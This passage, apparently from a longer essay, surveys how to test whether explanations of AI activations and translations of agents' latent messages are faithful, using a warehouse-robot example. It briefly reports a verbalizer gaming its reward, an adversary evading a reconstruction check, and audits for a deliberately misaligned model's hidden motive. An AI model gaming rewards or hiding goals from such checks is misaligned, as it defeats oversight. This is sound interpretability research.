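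This is a draft about a single verbalizer, and its one-claim comparison covers only 35 conversations. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original explanations were true, which Lek and colleagues' figures make doubtful. If the original claim was already false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and neither would be expected to give a better reconstruction, which would move the result towards 50 per cent. But that explanation hardly defends the reconstruction test, since it means that the false original had passed it.

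Dingeto audited a released Qwen verbalizer on a larger scale, altering 1,517 specific claims one by one. The explanations as a whole reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Only about 2 per cent of the alterations noticeably changed the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because in a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method detected that topic only 28 per cent of the time. Still, masking the content words ruined the reconstruction while paraphrasing did not, so it seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

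Some of the missing details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts from the activations. The probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. If a verbalizer has learned to write detailed snippets but gets a vector with few details, it may add details that the vector doesn't contain.

Denamganaï explains the cause by treating the verbalizer and reconstructor as the sender and receiver in a game. In training, the receiver has to rebuild one activation, with no alternatives to rule out. A supervisor, however, has to decide between several accounts of the same activation. Messages in the easier photograph games could be vague for the same reason.

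Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. In their example, an explanation says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that in this state the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. They call an explanation faithful if it is right about the state's role in producing the output. This is narrower than being right about what a message conveys, but the argument applies to both, as the copyright example shows.

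### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so even a true claim may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two older methods for this problem. Patchscopes inserts one activation into another run of a model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations at every position of a layer.

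The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same model the input text and the question, but not the activations.

| Average accuracy | Llama3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With Llama3, LIT did beat the baseline on the two questions about athletes, but it lost or tied on the rest. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the recovered text. On most of the questions this worked about as well as LIT. A verbalizer could therefore pass these tests by working out what the target model had read and answering from its own general knowledge. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar concession about their own accuracy tests: a language model with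 the full input would probably do well on all of them.)

To find out which model's knowledge the answers reflect, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a favourite food and taught these facts to one or both models.

| Who had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

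The first row has more than one possible explanation. The target could recall the facts, but its activations may not have contained them in a readable form. In the second setting, even a probe trained on the target's activations reached only 0.18 to 0.38. The last row is stronger evidence against the verbalizer, because the target had no information about these people, so a faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report. Each attribute had only about ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but a verbalizer that guesses from a memorised list is still not reading the activation.

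A translation of an agent's message can therefore be informative and correct but still misstate what the sender conveyed. If the patrol robot's message conveys only that aisle 3 is blocked, a verbalizer trained on warehouse records might add that a worker is picking stock there, because that is usually why an aisle is blocked. Messages between different kinds of model can also be harder to translate. When Li and colleagues gave Llama3's activations to a LIT verbalizer built from Ministral, accuracy on the original questions fell to between 0.00 and 0.20.

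### What the explanations get right

Natural language autoencoders have an advantage here, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and so begins with the same knowledge. There is also decent evidence that some of what the explanations convey is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details, and that most false claims were at least related to the text. When they compared the explanations at ten neighbouring positions, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. (Repetition is not proof, as a verbalizer can make the same mistake each time, just as Cope and McBurney's decoder did on the grid.)

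Their most direct evidence comes from editing an explanation and checking whether the target model's output changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it rhymed this with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the target's activation. The model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed on the new theme, with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme, although Claude Haiku 3.5 did.

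Unlike reconstruction, this test checks a behavioural prediction that could fail, as does Gazzaev and colleagues' experiment of altering one fact and checking the receiver's answer. The result supports only the explanation's claim about the rabbit. The explanation also included a quoted line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt, and the rhyme is no evidence for the jacket.

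A second experiment used a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. The edit did not mention the model's eventual answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a belief that influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards some output, would respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment is also fragile, because the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

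The explanations have also helped in audits. Those of the Russian replies led the researchers to the faulty training data. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

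In a more formal test, an automated auditor had to uncover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when auditors had no access to the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and under 3 per cent without the tool. When auditors could search the documents that had planted the motive, the search alone worked well and the tool added nothing.

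The verbalizer in that test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of its answers may have come from its own weights. This is harmless in an audit, because the original model contains that information too. It matters a good deal when translating a message, because a supervisor wants to know what a particular vector conveys, and the sender contains much information that isn't in the message.

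Anthropic advises people to read the explanations for themes and to confirm findings by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is hardest to get for the things people most want the tool to find, such as hidden goals, and that the successful audits were cases where other evidence existed. Reading for themes also works less well for translation, because "Aisle 3 is blocked" and "a person is in aisle 3" have the same theme but differ in the kind of detail that the verbalizers get wrong.

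### Training for true descriptions

The simplest way to try to fix this through training is to reward the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. Dingeto tried this and the reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences in a way that raised the reward.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test instead. The standard test has a blind spot, because the reconstructor has to commit itself to one vector. Write $\mu(s)$ for the average of all the activations that could lie behind a text $s$. When activations have length one, the lowest expected loss that any reconstructor can achieve is

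$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(s) \rVert$$

The best possible loss depends only on the average of the activations that are still possible given the statement. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average is zero and the best possible loss is 2. A true statement that the activation is horizontal rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the best possible loss is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

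The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released verbalizer | New verbalizer, original method | New verbalizer, Flow-NLA |
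|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The new explanations were about as useful for answering questions as the old ones. They are an improvement, but more than half of their claims still lack support in the source. As Lek and colleagues point out, the new reward still favours text that predicts the activation, whether or not that text is true.

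Dingeto's solution is to train the model that produces the activations to keep chosen facts easy for small linear predictors to read from a hidden layer. In the artificial setting, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where about 45 per cent of the chosen words that a verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6 per cent without the special training.

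A separate probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen content, the probe ranked the true one higher about 96 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent without the special training. Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced true words in an explanation with false ones, choosing the replacements that the reconstruction score penalised least. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for false words. Against this adversary, the probe still ranked true above false 95 per cent of the time with the special training, but did no better than chance without it.

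Engineers who design their own agents could use this approach on messages, for example by training the patrol robot so that a simple probe can always tell from its vectors whether a person is in the aisle. But the models so far are small, and most of the results come from single training runs. The benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may make little use of the facts it keeps readable. The method also covers only the facts that engineers choose in advance. On words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model, so the method would not help with a distinction nobody thought to include.

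## How can test situations be chosen so that rival translations disagree?

To find out whether the patrol robot's message $z$ means "aisle 3 is blocked" or "a person is in aisle 3", the engineers need a situation in which the two translations lead them to expect different results. They may have to create that situation.

### A procedure, with a pallet

1. Write down the rival translations.
2. For each one, work out what the sender would send, or what the receiver would believe or do, in a range of situations.
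3. Find a situation in which these predictions differ.
4. Put the agents in that situation and record what happens.
5. Move confidence towards the translations that predicted the result, add any new rival that the result suggests, and repeat.

In the warehouse, two combinations are worth adding to the original pair of rivals: "a person is blocking aisle 3" and "there is a person or an obstruction in aisle 3". All four translations fit the original 200 tests. The table shows when each translation leads us to expect $z$.

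| What is in aisle 3 | Blocked | Person | Person blocking | Person or obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | no | no |
| A worker in the way | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A pallet in the way and nobody there | yes | no | no | yes |
| A worker in a side bay, with room to pass | no | yes | no | yes |

Suppose the engineers leave a pallet across aisle 3 and keep everyone out, and the patrol robot sends $z$. Two of the translations predicted this message. The engineers then remove the pallet and ask a worker to stand in the side bay, and the robot sends nothing. Only "aisle 3 is blocked" predicted both results.

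The second step assumes that the patrol robot sends $z$ whenever what $z$ conveys is true, and only then, which the translations themselves don't establish. The robot might have a separate message for pallets, and so not send $z$ even though $z$ means "blocked". Or $z$ might mean "person", and the robot might send it because it mistakes a high-visibility jacket left on the pallet for a worker. The engineers can reduce these risks by using a bare pallet and checking what else the robot transmits, but even a well-chosen test is not perfectly reliable.

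### How much one good test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a result $r$ should shift the odds between two translations, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(r \mid B)}$$

Let $A$ be the translation "aisle 3 is blocked" and $B$ be "a person is in aisle 3", with prior odds of 1:1. On the tidy floor, both translations give every result the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 1:1 after 1,000 such tests.

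Now suppose the pallet test is 95 per cent reliable, meaning the robot sends $z$ with probability 0.95 if $A$ is right and 0.05 if $B$ is right. If it sends $z$, the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the odds become 19:1 in favour of $A$. A second, independent test with the same outcome takes them to 361:1, or a probability of about 99.7 per cent. If the second test came out the other way, the odds would return to 1:1.

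The two tests have to be independent for this to work. If the robot's camera mistakes this pallet for a crouching worker, it will probably do so again tomorrow, and the second test may add nothing to the first. A stack of boxes at the other end of the aisle would be a better second test. Repeating a test is still useful when an agent's output varies by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a single run is not definitive evidence.

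The 361:1 odds also apply only to this pair of translations. "There is a person or an obstruction in aisle 3" also predicted $z$ in both tests, so its odds against "aisle 3 is blocked" did not change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about explanations of a network's internals, that evidence supports a class of explanations rather than a single one unless it rules out the alternatives.

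### Where the test situations come from

| Kind of test | Warehouse example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests from the same source | 200 more days on the tidy floor | whether the translator memorised its examples | any difference between features that always occur together |
| Shifted tests | another warehouse, or the night shift | that a translation fails somewhere | which of the many changes caused the failure |
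| Counterfactual tests, one feature at a time | replace the worker with a pallet | whether that feature matters, given the rest of the scene | effects that depend on a combination of features |
| Counterfactual tests, all features crossed | every combination of worker or none, passage clear or blocked | how the chosen features combine | features that nobody thought to vary |

Shifted tests take little effort and can expose a distinction that nobody had thought of, but whether they separate two particular translations depends on luck. For example, testing in a second warehouse with an equally tidy floor would leave the odds between the two at 1:1.

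Changing one feature at a time can mislead when either of two features is enough to produce the message. Suppose that $z$ means "there is a person or an obstruction in aisle 3", and the engineers start with a worker blocking the aisle. They replace the worker with a pallet, and the robot still sends $z$. They then return to the starting situation and move the worker into the side bay, and the robot still sends $z$. They might conclude that $z$ has nothing to do with people or obstructions. The robot stops sending $z$ only when they remove both, which leaves the aisle empty.

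Testing every combination of features avoids this, but the number of tests grows quickly. With ten yes/no features, changing one at a time takes 11 situations, including the starting one, while testing every combination takes 1,024. A reasonable compromise is to test every combination of the features on which the rival translations disagree and vary the others at random.

Researchers who test explanations of language models face the same choice. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests for changing only one concept at a time and for making random edits that produce incoherent cases. They add that if an altered case is too far from the original, predicting the model's answer may require knowledge that the explanation was not meant to provide. They chose real records that differed from the original in at most two features. These cases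 are realistic, but they also preserve whatever correlations exist in the world. For example, if nobody has ever left a pallet in aisle 3, the warehouse's logs won't contain the case the engineers need.

### Scoring belief as well as action

The pallet test works because the engineers watch what the patrol robot sends. The old delivery robot would detour either way, so to check a translation from the receiver's side, the engineers have to find out what the receiver believes.

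If the receiver can answer questions, they can ask it several after giving it $z$, and the same ones after giving it the translation $s$. Useful questions are ones on which the rivals disagree, such as "Is there a person in aisle 3?" and "Is there room to pass?" In Andreas and colleagues' example with three shapes, the question "Does the target have many sides?" would expose "few" at once, although "few" gets the right lever pulled every time. One way to score the answers is to take the largest difference over all questions $k$ and tested contexts $c$:

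$$d(z, s) = \max_{k,\,c} \big|\, P(\text{yes to } k \mid z, c) - P(\text{yes to } k \mid s, c) \,\big|$$

The largest difference is a better score than the average difference, because a single difference of 0.9 among twenty questions would give an average of only 0.045 if the other nineteen were zero.

The receiver might answer from its own camera or general knowledge, so the engineers should also ask the questions when it has received no message and when it has received an unrelated one. Its answers may also not reflect the beliefs it acts on.

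If a receiver can't answer questions, the engineers can give it new tasks in which the same belief has different consequences. They could fit the delivery robot with a horn, which is worth sounding only if somebody is there to move out of the way. A robot that believes there is a person in the aisle should sound the horn, and one that believes there is only a pallet should not. The engineers can also estimate how confident the robot is by varying the rewards, which changes the probability at which an action becomes worthwhile.

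The robot has to learn what a horn is for, but further training could change how it interprets $z$. It would be safer to teach it using scenes from its own camera, without sending it any messages, and then test whether it uses the horn after receiving $z$ and after receiving each translation.

### Does an explanation help anyone predict behaviour?

Researchers have run many similar tests on the explanations that language models give for their answers. Like a translation of a message, an explanation can have implications for untested situations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it lets a person infer what the model would do on altered inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will infer that it would also say that penguins can fly.

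Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes/no questions and explain their answers. They then used other prompts to generate related questions. When people could infer an answer from the explanation, they predicted what the model would say, and they were right 77 to 84 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find. The accuracy of the predictions barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02). This suggests that how sensible a translation sounds is a poor reason to choose it over its rivals.

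A score of 80 per cent is hard to interpret, since a reader might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. Later studies therefore measure how much the explanation improves the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a protocol in which a predictor sees the original context and a new question about it, then predicts the model's answer before and after reading the explanation.

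Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a similar before-and-after comparison with people and language models as predictors. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Replacing a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car", usually produced the largest gain for the weaker model. For the stronger model, changing words like "all" to "some" was among the best methods. When the researchers added helpful facts to the question, the stronger model already predicted 63 per cent of the answers without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The choice of test questions can therefore change how useful the same explanation appears.

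Mayne and colleagues ran a larger study, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. Five other models then predict its judgement of a similar patient. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

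The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. But 5 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A positive average gain is good evidence that explanations contain something useful, but it doesn't rule out that a particular explanation is misleading.

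Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used altered inputs to test several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. An automated investigator found odd behaviour in a model, edited the prompt and sampled 30 responses to each version. In one case, a model was asked about a function called randomNum(max, min), which doesn't treat its inputs as a maximum and a minimum, despite their names. The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in only one.

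A separate predictor then had to judge whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools helped it do better than the transcript alone, for either model studied or with predictors from three companies. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, they stated that the feature caused it in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious motive to find the tool useless.

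The result suggests that a description can mention the right things without helping a reader predict what happens when those things change. However, it covers only behaviour that a prompt edit can change, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool could have done. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the published case studies of the autoencoders, including the unexpected Russian replies. They report that Claude Opus could have guessed the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour.

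If the sender is a language model, the engineers could ask it what it meant, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and found that a different model trained on the same data did equally well.

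*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, by Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the procedure used on the pallet. Their system explains the decisions of an agent in a survival game. It splits a draft explanation into claims, and for each doubtful claim it edits the game so that the claim could fail. For example, if the claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the system can remove the iron and see whether the agent acts differently. It then marks each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive, and rewrites the explanation.

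Over 41 scenarios, the share of correct predictions from the explanations rose to 46 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. When the language model was asked to reflect on its draft without testing the claims, the share was 18 per cent. However, the test cases came from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims may have had easier tests than one that described a broader strategy. Rival translations should instead be given the same tests, including those that each is most likely to fail.

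### Swapping internal states

Engineers who can access the patrol robot's network can also create test situations inside it. An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what some part of a network represents:

1. Run the network on one input and record the state of the chosen part.
2. Run it on another input, but replace that part's state with the recorded one, and let the rest of the network carry on from there.
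3. Make the corresponding swap in the proposed explanation, which is a simple algorithm with named variables.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose one part of the patrol robot's network seems to control whether it sends $z$. The engineers record that part's state while the robot looks at a pallet with nobody nearby, then insert the recorded state while the robot looks at an empty aisle. The robot should send $z$ if this part represents "blocked", and nothing if it represents "person". The swap can distinguish the two hypotheses only because the recorded scene had a pallet and no worker.

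*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interchange interventions separate rival explanations better than removing parts of a network does. But many explanations can still pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They took two algorithms that compute XOR and looked for every way of matching the algorithms' variables to the network's neurons. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. A second method looked for smaller circuits inside the network that could compute XOR alone. It found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

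Larger networks had more perfect explanations, and fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of perfect explanations, although the reduction levelled off after four tasks. These were toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

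Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identify a more general weakness. To find a variable that is spread over many neurons, researchers usually train a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. In their experiments, language models had to read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and predict who receives it. A sufficiently flexible map produced a close to perfect match even for models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, so much of the match must have come from the map itself.

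The map passed a held-out test drawn from the same source as its training data, but Sutter and colleagues found that it failed when they used different names for training and testing. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, because its accuracy then follows the model's real ability more closely, but this assumes that the network stores information in a simple way. A flexible translator may pass a test without being faithful to the messages, like the verbalizers that answered from their own knowledge.

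These results make some translations more uncertain than others. Two explanations of how a robot works out that an aisle is blocked may disagree about which neurons are involved and still support the same translation. Translators have a problem when one explanation that fits the tests has a variable for people and another has a variable for obstructions.

### When the test situation is unnatural

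The main objection to these tests is that the engineers are studying the code in situations it was never meant for. If the patrol robot never saw a lone pallet in training, its response may be an accident of how its network extrapolates. The ordinary use of $z$ may then not settle whether it applies to the pallet, just as the ordinary use of "chair" doesn't settle whether a hologram of a chair is a chair. The test may also affect how the agent uses the code. An agent that keeps learning could start to use $z$ differently after a week of seeing pallets, and an edited camera image could confuse it for reasons unrelated to the pallet.

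Whether an odd situation counts depends on the range of contexts the translation is supposed to cover. If a pallet could end up in aisle 3 next year, what the robot sends in that case matters, however rare the event. If the robot responds erratically, no simple translation is faithful there, and a supervisor needs to know that. A situation that could never arise in the range can't count against a translation over that range, though it may still provide a clue about which features the sender responds to.

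Some checks can help to distinguish a real result from a disturbance:

- Stop the agents from learning during the tests, and repeat some ordinary tests afterwards to confirm that the code is unchanged.
- Make a harmless edit by the same method. If the engineers paste pallets into camera images, they should also paste in a patch of bare floor. If that changes the message, the editing is at fault.
- Repeat the test and vary details that should not matter, such as the pallet's colour. If the message has a settled meaning, the response should stay the same.
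- Compare staged cases with real ones, if someone has ever left a pallet in the aisle by accident.

Karvonen and colleagues used filters with a similar purpose, excluding edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as when the name of a story's heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after small changes to the prompt. Their conclusions were the same without the filters. Engineers testing a translation should keep unstable cases in the record and mark them as inconclusive, since discarding them would make the message's meaning look more certain than it is.

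Chen and colleagues recommend that a model's developers and users decide which range of altered inputs they care about. For the patrol robot, the engineers might claim that "Aisle 3 is blocked" is a faithful translation of $z$, as the March version of the software sends it, in daylight, with or without a worker in the aisle, and with the passage either clear or blocked by boxes, pallets or people. This specifies the version of the sender, the features that the engineers varied and the conditions that they held fixed. The claim does not cover forklift trucks or the night shift.

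It is best to write down the range of situations the translation is meant to cover before running the tests. If the translation fails at night and the engineers then add "in daylight", the narrower claim may be true, but they should also report the failure. Otherwise they could rescue almost any translation by excluding each situation where it fails.

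## How does one search for a counterexample, and what does an unsuccessful search show?

The pallet test started from rival translations the engineers had already thought of. Often the engineers have only one translation, which has passed every test so far, and nobody has thought of the right rival. They can then have a computer search thousands of situations for one in which the translation fails.

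### What to search for

Write $\tau(z)$ for the translator's sentence for message $z$. Write $R(m, c)$ for the probabilities of the receiver's possible responses when it gets $m$ in context $c$, where $m$ is a message or a sentence. The responses can be actions or answers to questions about the sender's state. The search looks for a context $c$ in the stated range, and a message $z$ that can occur there, such that

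$$d\big(R(z, c),\, R(\tau(z), c)\big) > \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, such as the total variation distance, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the engineers fix beforehand. If the delivery robot detours 95 per cent of the time after $z$ and 40 per cent of the time after the translation, the total variation distance is 0.55. Some receivers react the same way to true and false sentences, so the engineers should also look for situations where the sender sends $z$ although $\tau(z)$ is false.

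A long search also produces false counterexamples. Suppose a robot detours exactly half the time whether it receives the message or the translation, and the engineers estimate each rate from 20 runs. The two estimates will differ by 0.5 or more in about one in 450 situations, so a search through 10,000 such situations would find about 22 differences that large by chance. The engineers therefore have to retest each apparent counterexample with new runs. If the receiver is a language model, each run should be a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the same advice for testing an altered input that a model proposed to explain its own answer, because the earlier answer could bias the new one.

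The engineers can also compare two messages. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same translation $s$, but the receiver's responses to them differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in some context. By the triangle inequality, its response to $s$ differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from its response to at least one of them. So at least one has a counterexample, and the engineers can find this out even if the receiver can't read English. The shared translation may be vague rather than false. For example, "there is an obstruction in aisle 3" might translate both a vector for people and a vector for pallets.

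In the reverse case, two messages have different translations but the same effect. This need not be an error. "Aisle 3 is blocked" and "there is no way through aisle 3" should have the same effect because they mean the same thing. "A person is in aisle 3" and "boxes are in aisle 3" mean different things, but the old delivery robot could only detour after either. The case is more suspicious if the receiver treats the two messages alike even where the difference should matter to it, as it would to a robot with a horn, which could get a person to move but not boxes. The translator may then have invented the distinction, although the receiver may also be ignoring the messages.

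### Random and guided searches

The simplest search draws situations at random from a simulator, runs the receiver in each one with the message and then with the translation, and keeps the cases where the receiver's behaviour differs by more than the threshold. It is easy to set up but can miss rare errors.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) compares random and directed searches for strings on which a neural network disagrees with an automaton proposed to describe it. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. For networks trained to recognise balanced brackets, the directed search quickly found short counterexamples. A random search that tried up to 1,000 strings of each length did not find them. When a network rejects nearly all strings, an automaton that does the same will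 agree with it on almost every random string.

A guided search uses the size of the disagreement to decide where to look next:

1. Start with some random situations and measure $d$ in each.
2. Make small changes to each situation, such as a lighter load or a lower speed.
3. Keep the versions in which $d$ is larger.
4. Repeat until $d$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ or the budget runs out.

If a lighter load raises the distance $d$ from 0.02 to 0.07, and a lower speed then raises it to 0.31, the search has found a candidate counterexample, because $d$ now exceeds the threshold of 0.2. But if the receiver's response differs only under one exact combination of features, $d$ is zero everywhere else and cannot guide the search.

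Researchers can also generate situations first and then use disagreement to filter them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write requests in which two values conflict, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests.

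Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether answers by five OpenAI models met OpenAI's published rules. The judges faulted all five in 9.7 per cent of the cases where the five disagreed most, against 0.7 per cent of the cases where they disagreed least. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to where to look, although the judges usually did not fault all five even in the high-disagreement cases. The judges agreed with one another only about 70 per cent of the time.

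Engineers with several translators could filter in the same way, running the agents only in situations where the translators' sentences lead to different predictions. The search would then need far fewer runs, but it couldn't find a mistake that all the translators share.

### Letting a language model propose situations

A language model can read a translation and suggest how it might fail. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar search for machines under computer control. One requirement was that a simulated car's speed not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The language model negated the requirement, reasoned that full throttle with no braking would give the highest speed, and proposed those inputs. In the simulator, the car went over 120. In other cases, the model adjusted its proposals after seeing the results of earlier ones.

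The model used the input names "throttle" and "brake" to decide what to try. A latent message has no such labels, so a model searching for mistranslations has to work from the English sentence and the context. It will probably be better at finding errors that make sense in English than errors caused by a quirk of the agents' code.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used such a search to test explanations of a network's internals. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into thousands of features, each of which responds to some kind of text. Other researchers had identified some features as signs of reasoning because those features responded more to worked solutions than to ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain words like "wait" and "let", so the features might have been responding to those words.

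Ma and colleagues began by inserting a few of each feature's favourite words into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. They analysed 248 of the remaining features as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Pro read the text that activated a feature most strongly, and proposed a hypothesis about the pattern that the feature detects.
2. It wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning. This counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts.
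3. It paraphrased texts with reasoning that had activated the feature. A paraphrase counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum.
4. It repeated these steps for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it had three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features passed as a genuine sign of reasoning. The search took about two hours on one graphics processor for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Many of the features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given". This is good evidence that the original explanations were too generous, but Gemini, which had been trying to refute those explanations, also made the final classifications. Since every feature failed, the results don't show whether a feature that did track reasoning would have passed.

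### Paraphrases, negations and other rules

Nobody has a dictionary of the agents' code, so a search can't check its results against the right answers. Software testers have a method for such cases, called metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. In symbols, a rule has the form

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

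where $f$ is the system under test. For example, if $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$, the two outputs should be the same. Here are four rules for the translation "aisle 3 is blocked":

| Change | Expected result | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the sentence: "There is no way through aisle 3" | the receiver's response stays the same | the receiver reacts to the wording |
| Negate the sentence: "Aisle 3 is not blocked" | the receiver's response changes | the receiver is not using the sentence in this context |
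| Replace the worker in the way with a pallet | the sender still sends $z$ | the translation is too broad or wrong |
| Move the worker aside so that there is room to pass | the sender stops sending $z$ | the translation is too narrow or wrong |

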